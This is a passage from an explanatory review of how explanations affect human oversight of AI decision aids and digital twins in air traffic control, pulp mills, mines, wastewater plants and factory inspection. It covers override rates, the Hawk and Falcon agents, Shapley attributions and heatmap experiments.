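Westin and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped controllers notice a separation they disliked. They divided the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the one the optimised advice aimed for. In conflict B in Italy, with the fullest explanation, the closer half typically left the separation unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by about 2.6 miles. If an explanation makes some people more willing to accept advice and others less willing, the average may not change.

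This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four sets of runs allow 84 comparisons between the halves. Eleven were significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and one of the eleven showed the opposite of the expected effect.

### When controllers want reasons

MAHALO gave controllers explanations whether or not they wanted them. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed controllers from four countries when they would want an explanation. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which software proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude, then considered 11 purposes an explanation might serve.

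All eight wanted an explanation to help them write a report afterwards, and seven wanted one to justify a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the software, or to find out why it treated two similar conflicts differently. Only half clearly wanted one when they disagreed with the advice. Some said they had no use for the reasons once they had rejected the advice.

Seven of the eight saw no need for an explanation when they agreed with the advice, and the eighth wanted one only on demand. Skipping the explanation saves time but weakens oversight. A controller and a computer can reach the same wrong answer from the same wrong altitude reading, and a controller who already agrees will not look at the evidence behind the advice.

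The purposes for which controllers most wanted explanations were the ones they ranked as least important to their work. They ranked safety first. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with eight people, but the interviews suggest why the two lists differ. During live work, these controllers wanted something very short, such as a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant aircraft on the radar. They wanted fuller explanations when reviewing recordings later.

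A trial in France supports the same conclusion. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024) tested three displays on 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied a computer's solution for up to a minute and then drew their own. The simplest display showed only the solution and the instructions to give. A heat map added green and red areas for safe and unsafe paths. A storyboard added a timeline, a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller did not act immediately.

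Participants understood the solution better with the plain display than with the storyboard, and found the plain display more acceptable than either the storyboard or the heat map. All 11 experts preferred the plain display, mainly because they could decide faster with it. The storyboard came closest to showing the time budget, but participants worried that reading it would distract them from the rest of the sector. The heat map could cover other information on the radar, but it also let people allow for things the algorithm ignored, such as turbulence.

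The experts already knew displays like the plain one, which gave it an advantage. The usefulness scores were also the participants' own opinions. Hurter and colleagues do not report whether the solutions participants drew were safer with one display than another.

### Why acceptance is a poor measure of oversight

If software gives poor advice, a good explanation should make controllers accept it less often. This thought experiment comes from *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of the MAHALO project. It undermines the MAHALO researchers' expectation that explanations would make controllers more favourable towards advice.

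Suppose a controller receives 1,000 suggestions, of which 900 are sound and 100 are faulty. The numbers below are invented.

| | Sound advice accepted | Faulty advice accepted | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 810 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 89% |
| With explanation | 855 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 87.5% |
| Accepts everything | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 100% |

With the explanation, the controller rejects 80 faulty suggestions instead of 20, and rejects fewer sound ones. The overall acceptance rate still falls slightly, and it would be highest for a controller who accepted every suggestion without checking.

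Real controllers sometimes come close to that last row. In the Swedish follow-up to MUFASA, some participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and one had followed every suggestion because there was "no reason to distrust them". Accepting the advice was reasonable there, because the researchers had told everyone it would always solve the conflict, but the same habit would be dangerous with advice that might be wrong.

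A rejection is also hard to interpret. In conflict B in Sweden, controllers often altered the optimised advice to bring the aircraft closer together. Those whose usual separation was furthest from the target typically reduced the advised separation by about 3 miles, from 10.5 to roughly 7. Both distances were above the legal minimum, so these controllers were narrowing a wide margin to one they found normal, rather than correcting unsafe advice.

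To measure oversight, researchers would have to plant faulty advice, as experiments on overreliance do. They would then have to count how much of it controllers stop in time and how much sound advice they reject. MAHALO varied whose preferences the advice matched, not whether the advice was correct, so its results cannot provide either count.

Controllers have ways of checking the tools they use now. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed work in two British control rooms and interviewed controllers. They found that controllers learn from colleagues where a tool tends to go wrong, compare it with other tools when in doubt, and follow their training never to rely on tools alone. Controllers would not yet have this shared experience with an agent that chooses clearances. They could start building it before the agent is introduced, by watching it work on traffic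 where its mistakes do no harm.

### A twin of the airspace over England

Project Bluebird provides such traffic. Its partners are the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, the UK's leading provider of air traffic services. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. This airspace lies above 19,500 feet and has 32 basic sectors.

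The twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. They include radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, controllers' clearances, agreements between neighbouring sectors, and weather. A live feed can also supply current traffic. The user picks a sector for an agent to control. Aircraft outside that sector follow their recorded paths, and once they enter it, the software simulates their response to the agent's clearances.

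Kritzinger and colleagues would class the airspace twin as a digital shadow when it runs on live data, because the agent's decisions never reach a real aircraft. When it runs on recorded traffic, it does not reflect current traffic. The twin is for testing agents, and no controller uses it to manage traffic.

Predicting how an aircraft climbs or descends is difficult because the controller lacks some of the facts. Leaving out a correction for temperature, the standard physical model is

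climb rate = (T − D) × V × f / (m × g)

Here T is thrust, D is drag, V is airspeed, m is mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The factor f is the share of the spare power that goes into gaining height rather than speed. Controllers usually do not know the aircraft's mass. Suppose thrust exceeds drag by 40,000 newtons, the aircraft flies at 200 metres a second, f is 0.8 and the mass is 60,000 kilograms. The aircraft then climbs at about 2,140 feet a minute. If it is 10 per cent heavier but otherwise the same, it climbs at about 1,950 feet a minute. After five minutes it is nearly 1,000 feet lower than predicted, which is nearly the full vertical separation minimum.

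The twin keeps this equation but learns corrections to some of its terms from past flights. For a descent, it replaces the standard drag with

D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

where h is altitude, μ(h) is the average drag curve for that type of aircraft, and each φ is a typical way in which flights depart from the average. The weights α are random, and the software draws them from a distribution that it has fitted to past flights. It treats airspeed in the same way. One draw gives one plausible descent, and many draws give a range. An agent that controls safely only when every aircraft behaves as the average predicts will therefore run into trouble in the twin, as it would with real traffic.

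### How well the twin matches real traffic

The published evidence mainly covers descents by the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in this airspace. Pepper and colleagues compared predictions with a week of real traffic from July 2019. With the average curve, the twin's typical error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard model. Its error in airspeed was 16.8 knots, compared with 23.0. The predictor's training data came from a three-month period that includes this week, so traffic from a later year would be a harder test.

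The researchers also checked whether the range of simulated descents resembles the real one by comparing how long simulated and real aircraft took to reach the bottom of the descent. Where the distributions of these times differ most, the share of aircraft that have levelled off differs by about 16 percentage points. There is no agreed threshold for this figure, so it is hard to say whether the match is good enough.

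The twin models types of aircraft rather than individual ones, which is an important limit. If one 737 is climbing slowly because it is heavy, the model does not yet use that aircraft's radar track to correct the forecast, and the error would show up in the residuals.

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, organise such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks one broad claim into smaller claims that evidence can support. Here the broad claim is that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses, and the smaller claims cover the data, the virtual airspace, the predictions and the connection to the agents. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin is accurate enough, and the case sets out what evidence they still need. It does not cover the safety of using an agent with real traffic.

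The framework shows how small errors in records can produce a convincing but false picture. A controller may tell a pilot to descend when ready, and the system may log this as an order to descend now. The simulated aircraft descends at once while the real one stays level. To correct this, the framework uses radar data to measure how long each pilot waited, and relabels the instruction if the delay was long. The warnings proposed for live use would flag late data and traffic outside the conditions for which the twin's predictions hold. An operator of any data-driven twin could use the second kind of warning, because it casts doubt on a forecast before anyone acts on it.

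### Grading Hawk and Falcon

The partnership used the twin's software to put two agents through exercises from NATS's five-month basic course. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon searches for efficient paths that keep all aircraft apart and bring them out of the sector as agreed.

The exercises took place in Medway, a fictional sector, so they tested the agents on the twin's platform but not on its copy of London's airspace. Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute sessions it had not seen before. An instructor watched each session and wrote a report on it, and a separate assessor decided the final grades from the reports. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass. The agents did not have to speak on the radio, and the instructors did not grade human qualities such as resilience.

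| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Coordination means handing each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and altitude. Falcon's design makes this a fixed requirement, which explains its good grade. In January, Hawk missed the agreed altitude three times. Hawk's developers changed its rules after reading the reports, and in August every aircraft left the sector at the agreed altitude. Carvell and colleagues report no second assessment of Falcon.

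Grades like these are useful only if instructors agree on them. In a separate check, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 sessions, some controlled by agents and some by human trainees. Their agreement about which performances were better was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), far above what random scoring would give. They were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees.

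### Separation kept but not ensured

Falcon failed on safety although no two aircraft came closer than the rules allow. The assessor objected that in several situations it had not *ensured* their separation. Controllers learn to give clearances that would keep aircraft apart even without further instructions.

Suppose aircraft A is at 30,000 feet and needs to climb to 34,000, while aircraft B crosses its path at 32,000. A forecast shows A passing through B's altitude with 7 miles to spare. An agent could clear A straight to 34,000, which is safe if the forecast holds. But if A's pilot responds late or the wind changes, the gap may shrink below 5 miles. A well-trained controller would first clear A to 31,000, which keeps it 1,000 feet below B even if the forecast is wrong, and then to 34,000 once the two have passed.

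With the direct climb, the agent's supervisor has to notice that the forecast is failing and turn one of the aircraft, perhaps within a minute or two. The stepped climb keeps the aircraft apart even if the supervisor is looking elsewhere or the radio fails. Ensured separation therefore gives the supervisor more time to intervene, which helps someone with thirty seconds left more than any explanation could.

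Hawk had the same weakness. The assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation, though Hawk's aircraft also stayed far enough apart throughout. Counting only broken separation limits would have given both agents a perfect score. The twin now also calculates a stricter measure, which allows for wide uncertainty and checks that the aircraft would stay apart without another instruction.

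Readable rules do not remove this problem. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, observe that agents like Hawk are easy to interpret but generally rely on the assumption that a standard manoeuvre in a familiar situation will be safe. A supervisor can understand such a rule and still not know whether the assumption holds for the two aircraft on the screen.

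### What behaviour does not reveal

After Hawk's first assessment, the assessor wrote that it was "not always evident" that the agent had taken the bigger picture into account. The instructors could see only what Hawk did. A late turn could mean that the agent had missed a conflict, or that it had found the conflict and was waiting for a better moment. A supervisor would want to step in at once if the agent had missed the conflict, but might leave it alone if it was waiting.

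Good behaviour is also ambiguous. In August, the assessor concluded that Hawk was planning ahead, because it now positioned aircraft early to make room for later climbs and descents. But *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) states that Hawk does not plan beyond its next clearance. Hawk's rules can produce a sequence of instructions that only looks like a plan. The grade may still be a fair judgement of how Hawk controls traffic, but a supervisor who believed there was a plan might expect Hawk to carry it through in a situation its rules do not cover.

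A trainee can explain a plan when an instructor asks. Keane and colleagues want agents to provide something equivalent, in a form that controllers already know:

- the path the agent intends for each aircraft, with the points at which it expects to give clearances
- circles round the other aircraft that influenced its decision
- its goals and how it weighs them against each other
- a complete log for later review

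They also suggest a contrastive explanation that gives the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. For example, the agent turned aircraft A to avoid B, but would not have turned A if B had been 1,000 feet higher. They warn against showing every step of the agent's reasoning, because nobody could read it in real time. Each agent also needs its own check that the circled aircraft are the ones that shaped its decision.

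Procter and colleagues have since tried the first two of these with controllers in the project's latest study, published in November 2026. The controllers watched Hawk and Falcon manage a simulated sector and said aloud what they thought. For both agents, the display circled the relevant aircraft and listed recent clearances, and for Falcon it also drew the planned paths.

The circles exposed a fault in how Hawk assessed traffic. Hawk had treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by one nautical mile every five minutes, and the controllers dismissed the risk. From the clearances alone, they would have seen that Hawk was overcautious but might not have known which aircraft was the cause.

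The display did less to explain why an agent had *not* done something. Hawk kept one aircraft on an assigned heading long after the controllers would have let it return to its own route, and they could not work out why. A circle shows what an agent took into account, but this question needs a contrastive answer that explains why Hawk held the heading instead of releasing the aircraft. Falcon's full plans showed the controllers what would happen next, but they covered so many aircraft together that one controller found them "a lot to interpret".

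Controllers' trust in an agent followed its performance more than the explanation they were given. When an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, the controllers became steadily more negative about it, even though they could see what it was doing. If an agent is poor, its display should lead controllers to trust it less.

These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part or compare sessions with and without the displays, and the controllers watched without having to take over. In a harder test, controllers would watch an agent that occasionally errs in a busy sector and would be able to intervene, and researchers would record how many errors the controllers stopped in time. The partnership aims to run an agent in the twin alongside live traffic, while people control the real aircraft.

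If agents reach control rooms, Procter and Rouncefield expect controllers to be either in the loop, approving each clearance, or on the loop, stepping in when necessary. British controllers must handle traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified for a sector, and hours spent watching an agent would not exercise the same skills.

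## Pulp mills, mines and wastewater plants: explanations for slow processes

An air traffic controller has a few minutes to turn an aircraft and sees the result on the radar soon afterwards. In a pulp mill, a change of settings may take hours to affect the pulp. The mill operator usually has time to read an explanation, but has to wait much longer than the controller to find out whether the model was right.

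### Hours to act and hours to find out

A pulp mill cooks wood chips with chemicals in a large vessel called a digester. Cooking removes lignin, which binds wood fibres together. Operators use the Kappa number to track how much lignin remains, and a common target is 30. Copper mines have a comparable step called flotation. Chemicals make particles of copper mineral cling to air bubbles, which carry them to the surface of a tank as froth.

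Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, class both as time-constant processes. The time constant τ describes how quickly a process responds to a change. In the simplest case, the effect after t hours is

effect = final effect × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Suppose extra heat will eventually lower Kappa by 4, and τ is two hours. Kappa falls by 1.6 in the first hour, by 2.5 after two hours and by 3.8 after six. An operator who checks after an hour sees less than half the effect, and may conclude the change was too small and add more heat than the pulp needs.

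The delay also makes it hard to judge the model. Suppose it forecasts at 10:00 that Kappa will reach 34 by the afternoon. The operator adds heat, and Kappa stays at 30. The heat may have prevented the rise, or the forecast may have been wrong and the heat had no effect. By then other settings have probably changed, and another shift may be on duty. A residual test like those in grid control rooms can check a forecast only once the forecast time arrives, and the result is hard to interpret if somebody has acted on the forecast.

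### What mill operators asked for

The EXPLAIN project (2022–2025) studied what explanations operators need in industries like these. Its 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden included the engineering company ABB, the mining company Boliden and the pulp producer Södra. *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a summary by ITEA, the European research cluster behind the project, lists eight use cases. Four prototypes reached at least level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which requires a demonstration in realistic conditions. One supports flotation operators, and the others detect anomalies, monitor vibration and inspect products.

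The pulp and flotation prototypes each forecast one quantity from a plant's sensor readings and leave every action to the operator. If they ran on live data, they would be digital shadows in Kritzinger's scheme, each of only one step in its plant.

For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues began by observing ten operators at work, in hour-long sessions in the control rooms of two Swedish mills. When Kappa drifts, the operators need to know whether it will stay within limits and, if not, what to adjust. They plot related sensor readings on one graph and look back up to eight hours for anything unusual. If that isn't enough, they search weeks, months or up to a year back for a similar situation and see what worked then.

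In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed five pulp-mill operators and then held design workshops with six to learn how operators would like to respond to a forecast. The workshop participants had little interest in rating the model's predictions, because that would help the model's developers but not the people running the digester. They preferred a graph into which they could drag a planned action, such as more cooking, or a fact the model lacks, such as wet wood chips. The forecast would then change to show the result, giving operators a what-if explanation, and their input would give developers information about the plant.

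Three other operators tried a clickable mock-up of this graph and liked it. One said that "today we guess a lot". The mock-up could test whether people understood the controls, but not whether the forecasts would be right.

The design's model also forecasts Kappa only 90 minutes ahead, although the paper notes that adjustments typically take several hours to show. In the example above, the forecast would include only about half of the eventual change. If the effect took two hours to begin, the graph would show no change from the adjustment.

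### Trying out the explanations

Brorsson and colleagues tested an earlier dashboard with 14 operators, eight from flotation and six from pulp. It displayed a forecast, a record of how accurate earlier forecasts had been, the weight the model gave to each sensor, and graphs of the readings. For safety, the sessions took place away from the control room. Each had three parts:

1. The operator explored the dashboard and described aloud what each part seemed to show.
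2. The researchers covered a new forecast with a piece of paper, and the operator tried to predict it from the explanations.
3. The operator answered interview questions and filled in a questionnaire.

The second part tests whether people understand how the model reaches its output. Only two of seven pulp operators and two of six flotation operators used the explanations to make their prediction, though these counts do not match the numbers of participants given elsewhere in the paper. The rest used the sensors they watch every day to predict where the process was heading. All the flotation operators struggled to find what they needed, and the dashboard left out sensors they normally rely on.

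Brorsson and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the test, because it no longer measures understanding of the model. The operators' habit is useful for oversight, though, because predicting Kappa independently gives them something to compare with the model's forecast. If they reasoned from the model's weights, they would tend to repeat its mistakes. The paper does not report how close the predictions came to the model's output or to the real process, so it cannot show which method worked better.

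The interviews in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) uncovered more serious misunderstandings. Most participants thought the model adjusted the important quantities itself, when it only made forecasts. The assumption was natural because their plants already have software that sets valves and doses chemicals. It could be harmful in a slow process, because an operator who believes the model is correcting Kappa may wait hours before noticing that nothing is happening.

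Participants who knew less about AI also took a sensor's weight to mean that its reading would cause the forecast change. They were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa, although recent values are an obvious predictor of the next ones. The flotation model used the day of the month, which meant nothing to the people running the plant. Some operators mistook the range that described the accuracy of past forecasts for the range in which the process should stay. Even after being corrected, they generally did not use the range to judge the forecast.

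The weights did help in one way. They guided people to the sensors worth examining first.

The next pulp prototype copied how operators search for similar past cases. The user sets an acceptable range for Kappa, such as 27 to 32. The software finds the five past situations most like the present one in which Kappa stayed within that range, and plots their sensor readings beside the current ones. Its designers call this a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to differ for the outcome to change. They acknowledge that it is a simple version, because it does not find the smallest change that would alter the outcome.

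Five operators tried this prototype in February 2024. Four said that past cases and sensor weights together best helped them understand the forecast. Three found the past cases alone more helpful for finding an adjustment, and one chose both. The operators also wanted to know more about each past case, such as when it happened and what outside factors were involved. Two situations can have similar readings but different wood, and an action that preceded a recovery did not necessarily cause it. Some sensor names in the prototype were wrong, so the operators had to treat it as a mock-up.

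| Study | Operators | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to two pulp mills | 10 | How they work and what they need |
| What-if graph | 5 in interviews, 6 in workshops, 3 in trials | Preferences and reactions to a mock-up |
| Forecast dashboard | 14 | What they used to predict a hidden forecast, and their opinions |
| Past cases | 5 | Ratings and preferences |

None of these studies measured whether explanations led to better interventions or steadier pulp.

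### What the guidebook recommends

The EXPLAIN project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* (2025), a guidebook for companies, draws on this work. For forecasts, it recommends showing the uncertainty and letting operators compare the present with similar past cases and explore how different actions might change the outcome. It warns that feature attributions are often based on correlations, while operators think in terms of causes. It also advises companies to get the model working well before trying to explain it, and to consider whether ordinary statistics or fixed rules would be enough.

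The project's flotation dashboard follows much of this advice. It shows past cases, sensor graphs, an uncertainty band around the forecast, and a list of alternative models. Operators liked seeing past strategies but found old curves drawn over current ones confusing, and some did not understand the uncertainty band.

They also appreciated being able to choose between models, though they found the sensor graphs more useful. Hashmati and colleagues also favour offering this choice, partly because a model that operators stop using can be replaced. But in a slow process, an operator has to pick a model long before the result is known, and may pick the one that agrees with what they already believe.

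The guidebook also notes that retraining a complex model can take hours or days. An operator's correction may therefore improve next week's forecasts but not today's. To handle the current problem, operators have to reject the forecast or work around it.

### How Shapley values share out the credit

The sensor weights in the EXPLAIN pulp and flotation prototypes came from the forecasting model itself. They show how much the model uses each sensor, but not whether a reading raises or lowers the forecast. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, show that direction. The SHAP software has made them a popular form of feature attribution.

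In an invented example, a mill aims for a Kappa of 20, and a model forecasts Kappa from two readings, the chemical charge (how much cooking chemical goes in) and the temperature. Without either reading, the model's average forecast is 20. With today's charge alone the forecast is 24, with today's temperature alone 22, and with both 32. The method adds the readings one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the forecast.

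| Order of adding the readings | Credit to charge | Credit to temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Charge, then temperature | 24 − 20 = 4 | 32 − 24 = 8 |
| Temperature, then charge | 32 − 22 = 10 | 22 − 20 = 2 |
| Average | 7 | 5 |

The credits add up to 12, the difference between the forecast of 32 and the baseline of 20. Separately, the two readings would add 4 and 2. The other 6 comes from their combination, and the method splits it equally between the two readings.

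For n readings, the credit for reading i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of readings that leaves out i, |S| is the number of readings in it, and v(S) is the forecast when the model has only those readings. The sum runs over every such set. Each extra sensor doubles the number of sets, so software often estimates the result.

An operator who sees "charge +7, temperature +5" knows which readings raised the forecast, but still has to decide how to respond. The input with the larger credit is not necessarily the better one to adjust, because the charge may already be at its limit while the temperature is easy to change. In a model with more inputs, the largest credit might go to the wood's moisture, which nobody in the control room can change.

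If the charge returned to a typical value and the temperature stayed the same, the model's forecast would fall by 10, from 32 to about 22, so the 7 is not the size of the improvement to expect. The figures also do not show how soon a change would take effect, and an adjustment that takes four hours to act cannot help pulp that leaves the digester in two hours.

The model may also have learned a correlation that is not causal. More cooking chemical normally removes more lignin, which lowers Kappa. But suppose operators at this mill add chemical whenever the wood is hard to cook. In the mill's records, a high charge then goes with a high Kappa, so the model correctly predicts a high Kappa when the charge is high. The attribution accurately describes the model, but not how the digester responds to a change in the charge. An operator who cuts the charge to remove the 7 attributed to it will raise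 Kappa instead.

A what-if graph built on the same model would have the same fault, and would be more tempting to trust because it would show the false improvement as a curve. Engineers need to check the model against physical knowledge or deliberate trials in the plant before offering such a graph.

### One suspect sensor in a wastewater plant

Attribution may be more useful for deciding whether to believe a forecast than for choosing a setting. *Wastewater Membrane Bioreactors* (Al-Rashed, 2026) reviews models and digital twins of plants where bacteria break down waste and a pump then draws the water through fine membranes. The membranes gradually clog, and the pressure across them rises. Operators can scour them with air bubbles, pause the filtering or clean them with chemicals.

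In an invented example from the review, a model forecasts that the pressure will exceed its limit within four hours. Shapley values divide the forecast as follows, in kilopascals:

- concentration of sludge: +2.1
- short time for the water to stay in the tank: +1.4
- high inflow: +0.6
- scouring air: −0.8

Together these put the forecast 3.3 above the model's baseline. Al-Rashed concludes that the operator should increase the air and prepare to pause filtration, and that this takes no specialist knowledge of machine learning. It does take knowledge of the plant, because the sludge contributes most to the forecast but the recommended action changes the air, which was already holding the pressure down. The operator has to know that air scours the membranes and that there is enough capacity to blow more. A needless increase is expensive, since scouring air accounts for 60 to 75 per cent of the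 energy such plants use.

Al-Rashed also provides a stronger argument for attribution. Attribution shows operators which readings drive a forecast, so they can judge whether those readings reflect the plant or a measurement error, and override the forecast if the readings are wrong. Suppose the sludge reading jumps just after a technician cleans the sensor. The operator sees that this reading accounts for most of the predicted rise, takes a sample by hand and finds that the concentration is normal. That one sample avoids several hours of extra air. The warehouse operator also needed to trace a decision back to its data, and the operator here has four hours to do it.

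Attribution is best at exposing a faulty sensor when its reading is unusual. If the sludge thickens while the sensor stays stuck at its normal value, the model may forecast no problem. The attribution will give the reading little or no credit, so it will not draw attention to the sensor. Attribution can therefore help expose a false alarm, but it is much less likely to reveal a problem the model has missed.

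The review describes no test in which operators used attributions to catch a faulty sensor, and it presents the override as something a future twin would make possible. None of the twin studies it covers documents a full-scale plant that combines forecasts, explanations and operators. Few of the forecasting studies report uncertainty, although, as Al-Rashed points out, an error of 2 kilopascals calls for a different response from an error of 12. In the example above, an error of 12 would make a predicted rise of 3.3 almost meaningless, even if the software showed how much each sensor contributed to the prediction.

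### Are attributions actionable?

In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, a survey of systems that adapt to factory workers, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) are less favourable. They write that attributions make sense to data scientists but are "rarely actionable for factory floor operators". In their example, a system that estimates how tired workers are used Shapley values to identify the movement of a chest sensor and the worker's maximum heart rate as the main signs of fatigue. A worker or supervisor cannot tell from either what to change. They would prefer an instruction such as lowering a workbench so that the worker does not have to reach overhead.

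This example differs from process control because a heart rate is only a symptom of fatigue, whereas some inputs to a pulp or wastewater model are settings that operators can change. The survey also reports no experiment in which operators failed to act on attributions, and it calls for user studies of the instructions it recommends instead.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as an action. Checking a sensor, inspecting a machine and rejecting a forecast are all interventions or steps towards one, and operators doing these things benefit from knowing where to look. In another EXPLAIN prototype, which detects anomalies in a power plant, operators rated feature attribution as the most helpful explanation because it could direct a colleague to the site of the fault. To change a setting, operators need to know about causes, amounts and delays, which attribution does not supply. This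 is consistent with the finding that three of the five pulp operators preferred past cases when they had to find an adjustment. However, these findings are all based on opinions about usefulness.

Giving operators instructions instead of attributions could also weaken their awareness, as the aid in the simulated chemical plant seems to have done. In a slow process, operators have time to check an instruction against the readings behind it and the expected course of the next few hours, so the display can show all three.

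As in air traffic control, a test of this would need planted faults. Using a plant simulator would save researchers from waiting hours for each result. In some runs a sensor would read too high, in some a sensor would be stuck at its normal value, and in some there would be no fault. Operators would see the forecast with an attribution, with past cases, or alone. Researchers would count the forecasts that operators rejected and the adjustments that brought the process back to its target.

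## Factory inspection and maintenance: experiments with explained predictions

In experiments on inspection and maintenance, all participants see the same kind of prediction, some predictions are wrong, and researchers compare decisions made with and without an explanation. This is part of the test that is still missing in process control, where the chemical-plant experiment could not separate the effect of the explanation from the effects of the accompanying warning and advice.

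These experiments test predictive models, not full digital twins. The software classifies a photograph or a set of sensor readings, and the participants' decisions have no effect on a running machine. Participants still face much the same decision as a twin's operators, because they see a model's output and have to accept or overrule it.

### Two override rates

A person who oversees a model can fail by accepting a wrong output or by overruling a correct one. Two rates measure this:

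errors caught = wrong outputs overruled / all wrong outputs

needless overrides = correct outputs overruled / all correct outputs

A perfect supervisor would reject every wrong prediction and no correct ones. The two rejection rates have to be reported together, because someone who rejects everything also rejects every wrong prediction, and someone who accepts everything also rejects no correct ones. If an explanation raises both rates by the same amount, it has probably made people more suspicious without making them better at telling wrong predictions from correct ones.

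Overall accuracy can hide the first rate. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, a person who accepts every output is also right 95 per cent of the time but catches none of the model's errors.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland to inspect photographs of printed circuit boards, copying a task the factory already does. The 48 workers in the final sample averaged almost 14 years' experience. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 boards, about 10 seconds a board, and 28 of the boards had a missing, wrong or faulty component.

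Every worker saw a quality score from 0 to 100 for each board. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the software could make mistakes, but not how often. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that matter most to the software's prediction. Here it marked the places where the board differed from a faultless one.

In a parallel study, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. They too saw either a score alone or the same score with a heatmap.

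| Measure | Boards, score only | Boards, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Errors caught | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Needless overrides | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of faultless boards that a worker approves and the share of defective boards that the worker rejects. A worker who approved every board would judge 86 per cent of them correctly but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50 per cent.

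In the factory, the heatmap improved both override rates. It cut the median error rate to about a fifth of what it was without the heatmap, and workers took no longer. Almost three quarters of the workers with the heatmap also outperformed the software alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6 per cent.

The evidence on errors caught is more limited than the percentages suggest. The software's published accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and flagging three faultless boards. On average, workers with only the score caught 4.3 of these five errors, and workers with the heatmap caught 4.8. The difference is statistically significant, but five different boards might have given a different result.

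Most of the gain in finding defects came from boards that the software had classified correctly. When workers saw only the score, they approved defective boards about 111 times in total. The override rates imply that the software had missed the defect in at most 15 of those cases and had flagged the board in at least 96. A low score indicates only that something on the board looks wrong, so a worker who searches for a few seconds and finds nothing may reasonably decide that the software is mistaken.

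### Why the heatmap helped less with X-rays

A heatmap suits this inspection because the worker can check the marked spot directly. If the mark is on an empty socket where a component should be, the board is defective, and if it is on a speck of dust, the worker can overrule the software. The check needs little expertise because everyone had a picture of a faultless board for comparison, according to an earlier version of Senoner and colleagues' paper. People with no factory experience, recruited online, gained almost as much from the heatmap as the workers did. Their balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the workers.

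Radiologists can find the marked spot just as quickly, but it may be a faint shadow that could be a lesion or a blood vessel, and they have no picture of the same lungs in perfect health to compare it with. The heatmap then gives them a reason to agree with the software but no easy way to check it. This may be why the radiologists with heatmaps caught fewer of the software's errors than those without.

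That drop might also be due to chance, because Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for it and it again rests on five wrong predictions, this time out of 50. They conclude that explanations make experts more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. The factory results support both claims, but the X-ray results support only the first.

### Higher acceptance, fewer errors caught

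Suppose a maintenance team reviews 1,000 predictions about its pumps, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. If the team behaved as the radiologists did, the results would be:

| | Score only | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 652 of 900 | 739 of 900 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 42 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| Overall acceptance | 69.4% | 78.8% |
| Errors caught | 58% | 51% |

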